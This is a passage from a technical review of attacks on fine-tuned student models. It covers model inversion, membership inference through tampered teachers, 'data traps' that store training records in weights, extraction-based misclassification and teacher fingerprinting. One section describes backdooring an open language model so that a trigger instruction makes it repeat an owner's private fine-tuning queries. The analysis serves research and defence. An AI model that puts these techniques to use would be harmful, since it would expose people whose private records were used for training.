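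The usual way to invert a model, which Ye and colleagues call direct inversion, is to send it many pictures and train a second network to turn the resulting confidence vectors back into pictures. Without querying the student, the attacker needs a substitute for it during this training. Ye and colleagues propose two methods, depending on whether the attacker has data like the teacher's.

With teacher data, the attack has three steps:

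1. Remove the teacher's last, fully connected layers and keep its convolutional layers, T_E. Train an attack model, G, to reconstruct pictures from T_E(x), which holds much more detail than the teacher's final scores.
2. Make a shadow model, A, by giving a copy of the teacher a new last layer with as many outputs as the student has. Connect it to a conversion model, I, which turns A's output into a list as long as T_E(x). Train A and I together on the teacher data and the few student samples, so that I(A(x)) comes close to T_E(x).
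3. Take a confidence vector S(x) from the real student and pass it through I and then G. The reconstruction is G(I(S(x))).

This description doesn't make clear why the last step should work. A and I learn only to reproduce T_E(x), without class labels. If A's outputs for Alice and Bob swapped places, and I's inputs did too, the training error would be the same, so nothing in the training makes A's outputs follow the order of the student's classes. Yet Ye and colleagues report that on faces A's confidence vectors were only 0.042 away from the student's, while two confident vectors for different people are about 1.41 apart. They may have used the labels in a way that the paper doesn't describe.

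Without teacher data, the attacker enlarges the small set of student samples instead. One technique adds noise to a sample x. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, sets how much of the original to keep, and random noise η replaces the rest. The attacker looks for the mask that minimises

‖T_K(m·x + (1 − m)·η) − T_K(x)‖ − λ Σ m

where the sum runs over all pixels. The first term keeps the teacher's representation at layer K close to the original's, much as in Wang and colleagues' misclassification attack. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most pixels as they were.

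The other technique fills the gaps with parts of a second picture instead of noise. If the original is a photograph of a woman, the second picture shows a different woman. The mask now contains only zeros and ones, and the attacker drops the second term so that larger areas can come from the other picture. Ye and colleagues want the noisy pictures to stay close to the original and the mixed ones to differ more from it, because an inverter needs varied examples.

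As written, both searches have the same best answer, a mask of all ones, which is useless because it leaves the sample unchanged. The paper's examples show altered pictures, so Ye and colleagues must have stopped the search early or added a condition they don't mention.

The attacker gives every new picture the label of its original and trains a shadow student from the teacher the same way the owner trained the real student. The attacker then trains an attack model to turn the shadow student's confidence vectors back into pictures, and uses it on the real student's vectors. Because the shadow student learns from labels, its confidence vectors list the classes in the same order as the real student's.

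Ye and colleagues also calculate how much quality the attacker can lose by training on synthetic pictures. If changing a picture changes its reconstruction by at most l times as much, then the reconstruction error for a synthetic picture at a distance ‖η‖ from a genuine one is at most (l + 1)‖η‖ higher than for the genuine one. This is only an upper limit, so the loss could be zero, and the calculation does not prove their conclusion that synthetic data inevitably gives worse results.

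### Results on faces and digits

For the face experiments, Ye and colleagues used 91,712 photographs of 526 people from the FaceScrub dataset. The teacher learned to recognize 426 of these people and the student the other 100. The best student had every copied layer frozen and was 95.32% accurate. In the other experiment, the teacher classified clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and the student classified handwritten digits (MNIST) after training on 100 pictures of each digit. Full fine-tuning worked best there, with 94.11% accuracy.

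The attacker's ten samples per class came from the student's test data. For the method with teacher data, Ye and colleagues gave the attacker the teacher's entire training set, which is more generous than giving it other data from the same distribution. For the other method, they made 20 noisy and 20 mixed versions of each face. Mixing worked badly on digits, so they used rotation and similar changes instead.

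The table shows the mean squared error between the original images and their reconstructions, so lower values mean closer reconstructions. Direct inversion is the baseline. The attacker had ten samples per class except where noted in the table.

| Student | Direct inversion | With teacher data | Without teacher data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.872 |
| 100 faces, as reported in a second comparison | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.874 |
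| 50 faces | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| 100 faces, 7 samples per class | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| 100 faces, 3 samples per class | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| 10 digits | 0.821 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| 7 digits | 0.845 | – | 0.887 |
| 5 digits | 0.863 | – | 0.895 |
| 10 digits, 7 samples per class | 0.889 | – | 0.897 |
| 10 digits, 3 samples per class | 0.913 | – | 0.923 |

Ye and colleagues also judged the pictures by eye. On faces, they found the method with teacher data almost as good as direct inversion, while the method without it produced slightly worse but still recognizable pictures. On digits, the method with teacher data "did not work well", probably because clothes and digits have few features in common. The method without teacher data nearly matched direct inversion.

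The errors don't support these judgements very well. The failed digits have an error of 0.863, which is lower than the 0.872 of the recognizable faces. The paper also doesn't say what scale it uses. G outputs pixel values between 0 and 1, but if the originals were on that scale too, a plain mid-grey picture would never have an error above 0.25, so the paper must use some other scale.

The differences between the methods are also small. Direct inversion of the 100-face student has an error of 0.834 in one comparison and 0.855 in another, a difference of 0.021 for what appears to be the same experiment. Its lead over the method with teacher data is only slightly larger, at 0.023. Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the errors vary by chance.

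In the tests with fewer samples, something besides the number of samples must have changed. Direct inversion kept its large dataset throughout, yet its error on faces rose from 0.834 to 0.935 as the other methods went from ten samples per class to three. Ye and colleagues say that the number of samples mattered on faces but had little effect on digits. However, the error without teacher data rose more on digits (by 0.088) than on faces (by 0.074).

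The number of classes had a more consistent effect. Every method did better when the student had more classes, as expected if a longer confidence vector carries more information about the picture.

A more basic question is whether the attack recovers the input or only its class. An inverter trained on mean squared error minimizes that error by outputting the average of all the images that could have produced a given confidence vector. Ye and colleagues derive that the ideal reconstruction equals the input, but this is possible only if no two inputs share a vector. If the student classifies every 7 with near certainty, the vectors are nearly identical, and the inverter outputs something close to an average 7 whichever one the student was given. The result is easy to recognize, but it would reconstruct only the class.

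A simple baseline could settle this. The attacker already has ten samples of each class and could average those from the highest-scoring class. If the attack's pictures are no closer to the originals than this average, the attacker has learned nothing from the vector except the label. Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison. A recognizable face is also a weak sign of lost privacy here, since the attacker started with ten photographs of everyone the student model classifies.

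The networks were also small, with three or four convolutional blocks. Ye and colleagues tried VGG-Face as a teacher but found its 16 layers hard to invert with their equipment. Their results are some evidence that an attacker can learn what a student's inputs look like without queries, but little evidence about whether this works on students of today's large encoders.

### Hiding the lower scores

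Since the attack depends on the confidence vector, Ye and colleagues consider ways to make the vector less informative. One is to flatten it by replacing each score yᵢ with

e^(yᵢ/t) / Σ e^(yⱼ/t)

where a larger t, called the temperature, makes the scores more alike. They decided against this because altered scores could be useless for medical diagnosis. It is also reversible. The logarithm of the ratio of two new scores is (yᵢ − yⱼ)/t, and the original scores add up to 1, so an attacker who knows t and sees precise scores can calculate the originals.

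They tested a filter that shows only the h highest scores. For the student with 100 faces, h had to be below 10 to give decent protection. For the digit student, some reconstructions, such as those of 0 and 6, still looked roughly like the original digits even with h = 2. They judged these results by eye and reported no error measurements. If the inverter draws an average 0 whenever 0 has the top score, hiding the other scores can't stop it, and the owner would have to hide the label too.

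The filter doesn't help the hospital because its student model has only two classes, so the top score also reveals the other score. The hospital could show only the label, but then doctors wouldn't see the model's confidence.

Hiding every score doesn't prevent class reconstruction either. One attack that Ho and colleagues tested sends queries and receives only labels. Its reconstructions showed the intended person 69.67% of the time when the target was a fully fine-tuned student of VGG16.

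### Freezing early layers as a defence

Attackers who attempt class reconstruction usually have the student's weights. They also use a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers w into a realistic picture, for example of a face. For a chosen class y, the attacker searches for the w that minimises

−log P(y | G(w)) + λ·L(w)

Here G is the generator and P is the student's confidence that the picture shows y. The term L(w), weighted by λ, penalizes unrealistic pictures. The method relies on a generator whose pictures resemble the private data. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes this weakness. In one of Ho and colleagues' tests, the attack's success on the same student fell from 90.87% to 55.60% when the generator was trained on a different collection of faces.

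Ho and colleagues defend against model inversion by freezing the student's early layers and training only the later ones on private data. They reason that weights that stay fixed during this training can't store anything about the data. In most of their tests, the undefended students also started from a public teacher, but their owners fine-tuned every layer. These tests therefore compare two ways of building a student from the same teacher.

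The experiments measure attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class. The arrows in the table show the change from full fine-tuning to frozen early layers.

| Student's task | Network | Weights trained under the defence | Student's accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 people | ResNet-18 | 76% | 94.22% → 91.12% | 88.46% → 22.36% |
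| 530 people | MaxViT | 59% | 96.57% → 93.01% | 79.63% → 21.17% |
| 1,000 people | VGG16 | 83% | 89.00% → 83.41% | 95.67% → 75.67% |
| 120 dog breeds | ResNeSt-101 | 58% | 75.07% → 79.54% | 91.90% → 60.88% |

Less accurate students are generally harder to invert, so the drop in accuracy might explain part of this. To check, Ho and colleagues saved fully fine-tuned students at earlier points in training, when they were less accurate. At a student accuracy of around 91%, the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time on the fully fine-tuned ResNet-18, compared with 22.36% on the one with frozen layers. This is good evidence that freezing layers itself makes the attack less successful.

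Two further tests suggest why it works. Ho and colleagues estimated how sensitive the attack's error is to the weights in each layer, and found that the early layers matter most for reconstruction, while the last ones matter most for classification. When they trained the first layers instead of the middle ones on private data, the attack became more successful, even though the first layers have fewer weights. With the layers frozen, the attacker can still find pictures that the student labels with nearly 100% confidence, but far fewer of them look like the right person.

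A teacher from a similar domain lets the owner freeze more layers, but it also helps the attacker. When Ho and colleagues trained only 2.1 million of VGG16's 16.8 million weights, a student of a face-recognition teacher was 81.48% accurate, and a student of an ImageNet teacher only 29.59%. When they trained 15 million weights, students of an ImageNet teacher and of a different face-recognition teacher were about equally accurate, but attack accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower for the student of the ImageNet teacher.

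Smith and colleagues question how much of the protection is real. Researchers had mostly tested defences against a standard attack with fixed settings, so a defence could succeed just by making those settings work badly. Smith and colleagues raised the attack's step size tenfold and changed its loss function. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, the push towards a class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the student's confidence in that class, so it vanishes as p approaches 1. One of their replacements makes the push about 1.05 − p, so the attack keeps refining the image. The next table shows attack accuracy on ResNet-152 students, with results for the most successful version of the attack in the last column.

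| Dataset | Student | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| FaceScrub | Frozen early layers | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| CelebA | No defence | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| CelebA | Frozen early layers | 28.1% | 51.3% |

Freezing still helps against the adapted attack, but on FaceScrub it now prevents about half of the successful reconstructions, whereas it had seemed to prevent about four fifths. A better attack might lower that share further.

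Attack accuracy also depends on the classifier used to evaluate the reconstructed pictures. Smith and colleagues used two classifiers to score the same set of reconstructions from a model trained to resist adversarial examples. A standard classifier recognized the right person in 43.0% of them, while a classifier trained on adversarial examples did so in 90.1%. They don't treat either score as the truth, but the gap shows that a low score can reflect the choice of classifier as much as the student model's privacy.

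They also found that, across many defences and training methods, models that resist adversarial examples better tend to leak more. This is probably because these models rely on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, which a recognizable reconstruction also needs. Defending a model against inversion may therefore leave it more vulnerable to misclassification attacks.

Freezing layers seems to create the same conflict, since Wang and colleagues' attack worked best on students with many frozen layers. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Ho and colleagues froze only early layers, and Wang and colleagues' attack on faces almost always failed when it matched a shallow layer. Freezing only the first few layers might give a student some protection from both attacks, but neither group tested such a student against the other's attack.

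### Recovering a student's training records

Oz and colleagues attack a student model that consists of a frozen public encoder and a small trained head with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Their attacker knows the weights of both parts. The attacker first recovers the internal representations of training pictures from the head, then uses the encoder to turn them into pictures.

The first stage relies on a theoretical result about networks that have trained for long enough. For a student with two classes, the head's weights θ approximately satisfy

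θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇h(zᵢ, θ)

where zᵢ is the representation of the i-th training picture, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on its class, and h is the head's score. The gradient ∇h shows how the score changes as each weight changes, and λᵢ is a number that is zero or positive. The weights are thus a sum of contributions from individual training records. The attacker knows θ and searches for representations and values of λ that make the two sides match.

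Records far from the boundary between the classes have λ = 0 and contribute nothing. In the experiments, the attack best recovered the pictures closest to the boundary. The hospital's most ambiguous X-rays would therefore be the most exposed.

The size of the head matters because each weight supplies one equation. The encoder outputs 768 values, so a head with 500 hidden neurons has about 385,000 weights. A training set of 100 pictures has 76,900 unknowns (768 values and one λ for each picture), so there are about five equations for every unknown. A linear head for two classes has only 769 weights and biases. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training representations, and many different sets of pictures give the same sum. Oz and colleagues' attack does struggle with linear heads.

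In the second stage, the attacker looks for a picture whose representation points in the same direction as the recovered representation. This takes about 30 minutes per picture on one graphics card, and the first stage produces at least 25,000 candidates, so trying them all would take about 17 months. Oz and colleagues observed that good candidates tend to resemble one another. They sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates within each of the 45 largest clusters, and turned only those averages into pictures.

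They tested students that distinguished two groups of dishes or told animals from plants, each trained on 100 pictures. Most were more than 95% accurate on new pictures. Many reconstructions clearly resembled particular training pictures. Reconstructions were best with the encoders ViT and DINO, and worse with the newer DINOv2. With CLIP, they mostly kept the subject but not the details. Class reconstruction on the same kind of student produced only pictures loosely related to the class.

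For most of these results, however, Oz and colleagues picked the best candidates by comparing them with the real training data, which an attacker wouldn't have. The clustering method doesn't need that data, but they report it only for one food classifier and for a separate model without a public encoder. The main results therefore show that the head contains the training pictures, while the clustering results are more limited evidence that an attacker could find them. The attack also works much worse if the owner trains without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Oz and colleagues didn't try the attack on fully fine-tuned students.

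The second stage is also a threat on its own, because some services, like the first of the three that Liew and Takahashi attacked, return or store internal representations. Anyone who intercepts a representation from an easily inverted encoder could reconstruct the picture without the student.

Maciazek and Allison use a different attack that also works on linear heads. The attacker trains many shadow students on known pictures, then trains another network, the reconstructor, to produce one of a student's training pictures from its weights. The attacker doesn't know any of the real training records or the random choices made during training.

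They also explain how a reconstruction attack can look successful without learning anything. Suppose an attack counts as successful if its output is close enough to any of the N training pictures. An attacker who ignores the student and always outputs the same picture succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − κ)^N

where κ is the chance that a random picture is close enough to it. If κ is 5%, this attacker succeeds 40% of the time with 10 training pictures and 87% of the time with 40. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measure how often the output is close to a picture in a fresh set of the same size, which the student never saw. This is the false-positive rate. The table gives the attack's true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%.

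| Student's task | Trained part | 10 training pictures | 40 training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits (MNIST) | Last layer | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Last layer | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Recognizing one person (CelebA) | Two small layers | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The attack is far better than guessing with ten pictures, but only about four or five times better with 40. This fits Tobaben and colleagues' finding that membership inference weakens as the number of examples per class grows, and it means owners with tiny datasets face the greatest danger. Protection also reduces accuracy the most for these owners. Maciazek and Allison found that adding enough DP-SGD noise to stop the attack lowered a student model's accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

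### Whether the studies conflict

Ho and colleagues recommend freezing layers to protect private data, while Oz and colleagues and Maciazek and Allison recover private data from students with almost every layer frozen. Ho and colleagues defend against an attacker who wants to find out what a class generally looks like. The early layers help with this, and freezing them removes that help. The other two groups recover individual training records. The head still has to learn from these records, and when there are only a few, each has a large effect on it. Ho and colleagues' students had tens of thousands of training pictures, compared with 100 or fewer in most of the other experiments. None of the three groups ran both kinds of attack on the same student.

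Ho and colleagues agree with Oz and colleagues that a student leaks less when fewer of its weights depend on private data. Oz and colleagues suggest smaller or linear heads and larger training sets as possible remedies. Maciazek and Allison's results show that a linear head isn't enough when the training set has only ten pictures.

Studies also disagree about differential privacy. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it ineffective against model inversion, whereas Maciazek and Allison could stop their attack with it, but with serious drawbacks. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any single record. If a class consists of 50 photographs of Alice, her typical appearance doesn't depend on any single photograph, so an attacker can still reconstruct her face. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to cover all of her photographs together.

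The gap that Ye and colleagues described in 2022 was probably narrower than it seemed. They listed a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues among the attacks on standalone models. But Ho and colleagues, who used the same target networks, say they followed that study by starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on a large set of celebrity photos. Those targets were fully fine-tuned students by the usual definition. Researchers had therefore already been inverting students, though they didn't call them that or use the public teacher in the attack.

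Later work has examined class reconstruction and training-data reconstruction much more thoroughly, at least for image classifiers. But in all four later studies, the attacker either has the student model's weights or can query it. None repeats Ye and colleagues' experiment, in which the attacker has neither weights nor query access and tries to reconstruct the input behind a single confidence vector. For a hospital that keeps its student model private but lets its confidence scores leak, the best available evidence is still the reconstruction errors from that experiment, which were measured on faces and digits and whose scale is unknown.

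## Experiments in which one attack serves another

Attackers can use one attack to prepare or strengthen another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, call the first a support attack and the second the primary attack. In one experiment, an attacker used adversarial examples to measure how much noise it took to change a model's label for each picture. This raised the accuracy of membership inference from 66.4% to 85.1%.

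Liu and colleagues leave out model extraction and attacks during training, two of the most useful support attacks in transfer learning. An attacker can alter the teacher so that the student later leaks its owner's data, or copy the student to find inputs that fool it. Each of these attacks fits two of Ye and colleagues' categories, so they are a good test of how well the classification separates threats.

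### Teachers altered to reveal membership

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, consider an attacker who has a list of records and wants to know which of them an owner will use for fine-tuning. An insurer with its clients' X-rays would be in this position. Before uploading a teacher, the attacker trains it further to minimise

α·L_other − (1 − α)·L_target

L_other is the teacher's average error on ordinary data, L_target is its average error on the listed records, and α sets the balance between them. The first term keeps the teacher useful, while the second makes it unusually bad at the listed records. The student's error on a listed record then drops sharply if the owner trains the student on that record, and stays high otherwise. The attacker queries the student and runs a standard membership test on its scores.

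This method worked poorly on language models, so Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, which makes the teacher memorise the listed records. Fine-tuning then strengthens the memorisation of records that are in the owner's data and weakens it for the rest. The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Teacher | Owner's data | Unaltered teacher | Altered teacher |
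|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Wikipedia text with personal details added | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT | Medical notes with invented patients added | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Only the teacher differs between the last two columns, so the comparison is sound. The image results are more reliable than the language results, which probably overstate the danger because Wen and colleagues put ten copies of each personal record into the owner's data.

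An owner would have little reason to suspect tampering. The ImageNet student was 74.79% accurate with the altered teacher and 74.95% accurate with the original. Before fine-tuning, the altered ClinicalBERT had a much lower error on medical notes than the original (1.42 against 5.01), so a hospital that compared the two might well choose the altered one. Its error was lower because the attacker had trained it on similar notes.

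Freezing the copied layers didn't stop the attack. When the owner trained only CLIP's last layer, the true-positive rate on ImageNet was 32.4%, compared with 2.4% for an unaltered teacher. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points. One likely reason the attack worked is that the alteration gives the listed records unusual representations, and such records have a large influence on W. With LoRA, the rate on personal details was 32.6%. Showing only the five highest probabilities reduced the rate on personal details from 87.4% to 44.8%, and compressing the finished student to 4-bit numbers reduced it to 15.0% but also made the student worse at predicting text.

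A backdoor doesn't automatically have this effect. The 2023 paper *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* reports that ordinary backdoors influenced membership inference less than poisoning aimed at particular records did.

### Traps that store training records

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, go further and recover the records themselves. Their attacker builds "data traps" into the teacher. A trap is a neuron with the output

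h = max(0, w·x + b)

The attacker chooses w and b so that very few inputs x make h positive. When a training record does, the next training step changes the trap to

w′ = w − ηg·x and b′ = b − ηg

where η is the step size and g shows how fast the student's error grows with h. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x. The attacker knows the original values and reads the new ones from the finished student's weights.

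For example, a picture with two pixels, x = (0.5, 1), opens a trap with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.7, because h = 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.4 is positive. If ηg = 1, the new values are w′ = (0.1, −0.2) and b′ = −1.7. Dividing the change in w, (−0.5, −1), by the change in b, −1, gives the original picture, (0.5, 1). If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no picture can open the trap again, because w′·x + b′ is at most 0.1 − 1.7 = −1.6. The record therefore stays in the weights until training ends.

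The trap closes only if g is positive and large. Feng and Tramèr connect the trap to a very large weight, so that when it opens, its output outweighs the rest of the model and the student assigns the record to an essentially random class. If that class is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 1/C for C classes, the trap closes. If the class is right, the trap keeps opening, which can ruin a transformer's accuracy. A trap in a student with 100 classes would close 99% of the time, but in the hospital's two-class student it would close only half the time. Feng and Tramèr mostly avoided the problem by using fewer traps than classes, and they report only runs in which the student remained usable.

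Most of the 64 traps in a simple network trained on CIFAR-10 yielded pictures almost identical to the originals. Transformers split an input into patches or words, so recovering one record takes a group of traps that open together. Feng and Tramèr recovered recognizable grey pictures from fully fine-tuned students of a vision transformer and nearly complete questions from those of BERT, dozens of records in all. The students were 83% accurate on Caltech 101 and 78% accurate at sorting questions into 50 types. The traps lowered accuracy, but an attacker might hide the loss by starting from a more capable teacher.

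An attacker who can only query the student learns less. On the simple network, Feng and Tramèr still recovered a picture with fewer than 10,000 queries. They used a technique from model extraction to find the input values at which a trap activates, so the attack combined tampering with extraction to reconstruct the picture.

Queries are enough for perfect membership inference about one chosen record. The attacker alters the teacher so that the first value in its representation is large for that record and zero for every other input. The first column of W then changes only if the record is in the owner's data. Even with DP-SGD, the leak came close to the maximum that differential privacy allows. Feng and Tramèr conclude that loose guarantees, such as those with ε above 8, are unsafe when the owner can't trust the teacher.

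They left LoRA to later research. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers fine-tuning data by tampering with both the pretrained model and the LoRA modules. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) concerns federated fine-tuning, in which a server combines updates from many participants. It reports recovering 59% to 79% of fine-tuning samples from language models, and finds that its attack also works with LoRA. *TriShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for that setting, assumes that the attacker sees every participant's uploaded gradients. An attacker normally sees much less of a student that one owner trained privately.

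### Language models that repeat their training data

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that needs only ordinary text answers from the student. Before publishing a model, the attacker trains it to follow a special instruction to repeat a user query from its training data that begins with a given word. The student's owner then fine-tunes the model on private queries and answers. When the attacker later gives the student the instruction, it repeats the owner's queries instead of the attacker's.

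The attack relies on the model being trained to predict the queries as well as the answers, so that it memorises both. Several frameworks, including Hugging Face's TRL, train this way by default. An owner who trained only on the answers would presumably be much safer.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 private examples at a time. An attacker who didn't know how the queries began recovered up to 76.3% of them word for word. An attacker who knew all the opening words recovered 94.9% from the largest model. Much of this recovery was due to the backdoor. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction recovered 39.6% of queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

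The attacker also gets many invented queries and has to guess which are genuine. The practical test slightly favored the attacker, because Zhang and colleagues took their list of likely opening words partly from Dolly, one of the two datasets they then tried to recover.

An owner might look for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training data, in words similar to the attacker's instruction. This recovered 26.7% of queries from the backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one, a difference that would reveal the attack. But when Zhang and colleagues used a nonsense instruction beginning "abc ijk xyz" for the backdoor, the owner's question recovered only 6.2% of queries, while the nonsense instruction recovered 35.9%. Longer fine-tuning could increase the leakage. Differential privacy reduced it but often made the model much less useful.

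*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) argues that attacks based on familiar opening words are poorly suited to stealing passwords and access keys, which are rare and look random. Its attacker alters the program code that comes with a model. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file, but a checksum for the weights alone would miss altered code.

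### Copying a service to fool it

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses extraction as the first step of a misclassification attack, without attacking the teacher. The victims are BERT models fine-tuned for four text-classification tasks. The attacker sends reviews or news articles to the victim and trains another BERT model on the confidence scores it returns. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, misspells them (for example, "agg" for "egg") and submits the altered text to the victim.

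The last two columns of the next table give the share of altered texts that fooled the victim. As a control, He and colleagues also altered texts with three methods that don't need gradients.

| Task | Queries | Copy's accuracy (victim's) | Gradient method | Best control method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 85.3% (85.5%) | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | 94.1% (95.6%) | 35.5% | 18.5% |
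| News topics | 112,000 | 90.5% (94.5%) | 47.5% | 25.6% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | 88.2% (97.1%) | 64.9% | 52.9% |

At Google's prices, the queries would cost between $7.10 and $520. He and colleagues conclude that the copy makes the victim more vulnerable, but their control doesn't isolate the copy's effect. The control methods' results also change with the number of queries used to make the copy, so He and colleagues evidently ran them on the copy too. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of a different way of choosing and altering words. To measure the benefit of copying, they needed to use the gradient method on a BERT model trained without the victim's answers.

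A copy fools the victim more often when the two share an architecture. On news topics, BERT-base copies fooled a BERT-base victim 47.5% of the time and a RoBERTa-large victim 27.7% of the time, although the copies of the two victims were almost equally accurate. Hiding the teacher's identity therefore seems to give some protection against attacks that use the copy, although it is a weak defence against copying alone.

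Returning only labels reduced the attack's success from 48.6% to 40.2% on Trustpilot and from 35.5% to 21.6% on Yelp. Adding heavy random noise to the confidence scores reduced it to 28.3% on Trustpilot, but it also lowered the service's accuracy from 85.5% to 63.2%. The copy made from those noisy answers was 82.7% accurate, which was better than the noisy service itself.

Wang and colleagues' attack works from the public teacher and needs only one query. Copying the student first takes thousands of queries, so a query limit should be more useful against that approach. However, the copy reflects the student after fine-tuning, which may help when the student differs too much from its teacher for Wang and colleagues' attack to work.

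### Sorting by goal and sorting by means

Each of these attacks belongs in one category by its means and in another by the harm it does.

| Attack | Category by means | Category by harm | Goal | Means | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Backdoor | Membership inference | Learn whether chosen records were used | Alter the teacher | Supply the teacher, then see the student's scores |
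| Feng and Tramèr | Backdoor | Model inversion | Recover training records | Alter the teacher | Supply the teacher, then read the student's weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Backdoor | Model inversion | Recover training queries | Alter the teacher | Supply the teacher, then see the student's text answers |
| He and colleagues | Model extraction | Misclassification | Get a wrong label | Copy the student, then alter an input | See the student's scores for thousands of queries |

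"Model inversion" here means reconstructing training data, which none of Ye and colleagues' four categories covers. The three altered teachers also lack the kind of trigger that Ye and colleagues require of a backdoor. Their definition of membership inference fits Wen and colleagues' attack better, because it allows for help from a second model.

Sorting the attacks by goal helps the hospital see who might be harmed. A leaked training record harms the same patient whether the attacker altered the teacher or queried the student. The hospital can work out what to check by sorting the attacks by means instead. Comparing the downloaded teacher with a trustworthy original would stop all three attacks that alter the teacher, but not He and colleagues' attack. Neither grouping is enough for choosing other defences. Training the early layers can remove Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, but it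 lets Feng and Tramèr's traps record data. Freezing those layers keeps the traps empty but leaves the backdoor in place.

The last three columns can describe all four attacks without a new category, but only if they allow enough possible entries. Yang and colleagues also record an attacker's goal and capabilities separately, but they allow only two goals, misleading a model and replicating it, so stealing training data has no obvious place. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, place "model poisoning targeting privacy dimensions" among attacks that precede fine-tuning. They also list objectives and access separately, but their five typical objectives do not include obtaining private data.

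The drawback is that one word no longer identifies an attack. The attack by He and colleagues needs two entries under means, in the right order, and an attack through the teacher needs two under access, one for before the owner trains the student and one for after. A reviewer counting studies must also choose which column to count by. The usual short names remain useful for single-step attacks because they already imply most of the entries.

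## Tests on services, apps and model repositories

Most laboratory attacks on student models assume that the attacker knows the teacher model. The owner of a private student doesn't have to name its teacher, so the results apply to real systems only if an outsider can identify the teacher.

### Identifying the teacher from outside

Wang and colleagues calculate a fingerprint image for each candidate teacher that brings every value in the teacher's representation at layer N−1 as close to zero as possible. If the student's owner froze all the copied layers, the correct teacher's fingerprint reduces the formula S(x) = W·T(x) + b to S(x) = b, leaving only the student's biases. These biases were nearly equal in the students they examined, so every class receives about the same confidence. A fingerprint for the wrong teacher doesn't cancel W·T(x), so the student usually favours a few classes, as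 it does with an ordinary picture.

In the flower classifier, an image with the representation (0, 0) gets raw scores of 0 and 0.5. Its confidence vector is (0.38, 0.62), which is more even than the daisy picture's (0.73, 0.27).

Wang and colleagues measure this evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one class out of many has nearly all the confidence. They tested seven students, each from a different teacher, with ten fingerprint images per candidate teacher. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for a wrong one, so they suggest a cut-off of 0.1. The method also distinguished two versions of InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights.

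It fails when the owner has trained some of the copied layers. On the traffic-sign and flower students, the coefficient was always above 0.839. An attacker can still infer from a failure that either the teacher isn't among the candidates or the owner trained some of the copied layers. Representation matching is less likely to work in either case, so the attacker can move on to a more vulnerable student.

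An owner can block this method by returning only labels. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs only labels. For each candidate teacher, the attacker takes ordinary photographs and computes a synthetic image for each one that has nearly the same representation in that teacher. The synthetic image often looks like noise. A student of that teacher will usually give both images the same label, so the attacker sends many pairs and picks the candidate with the most matches.

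They tested 126 students of seven teachers, all with frozen copied layers. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Pairs per candidate | Correct, starting from photographs | Correct, starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 50.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 62.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 65.1% |

With 50 pairs for each of seven candidates, Chen and colleagues' method uses 700 queries, compared with 70 for Wang and colleagues' method. In a direct comparison, the two methods were about equally accurate once Chen and colleagues used more than ten pairs per candidate.

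A student can also give two unfamiliar pictures the same label by accident. One digit classifier built on VGG19 gave matching labels to 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet, a different teacher. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter rule, which ignores matches on the most common label and requires at least seven other matches. They prove that a student assigning labels at random would pass less than 1% of the time. Every identification that passed was correct, but only about a third passed when the attacker started from noise.

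Accidental matches would be more common for the hospital's model because it has two classes. Student models built from VGG16 to tell dogs from cats matched on 66% to 86% of the pairs made for VGG19, but the correct teacher still ranked first in these tests.

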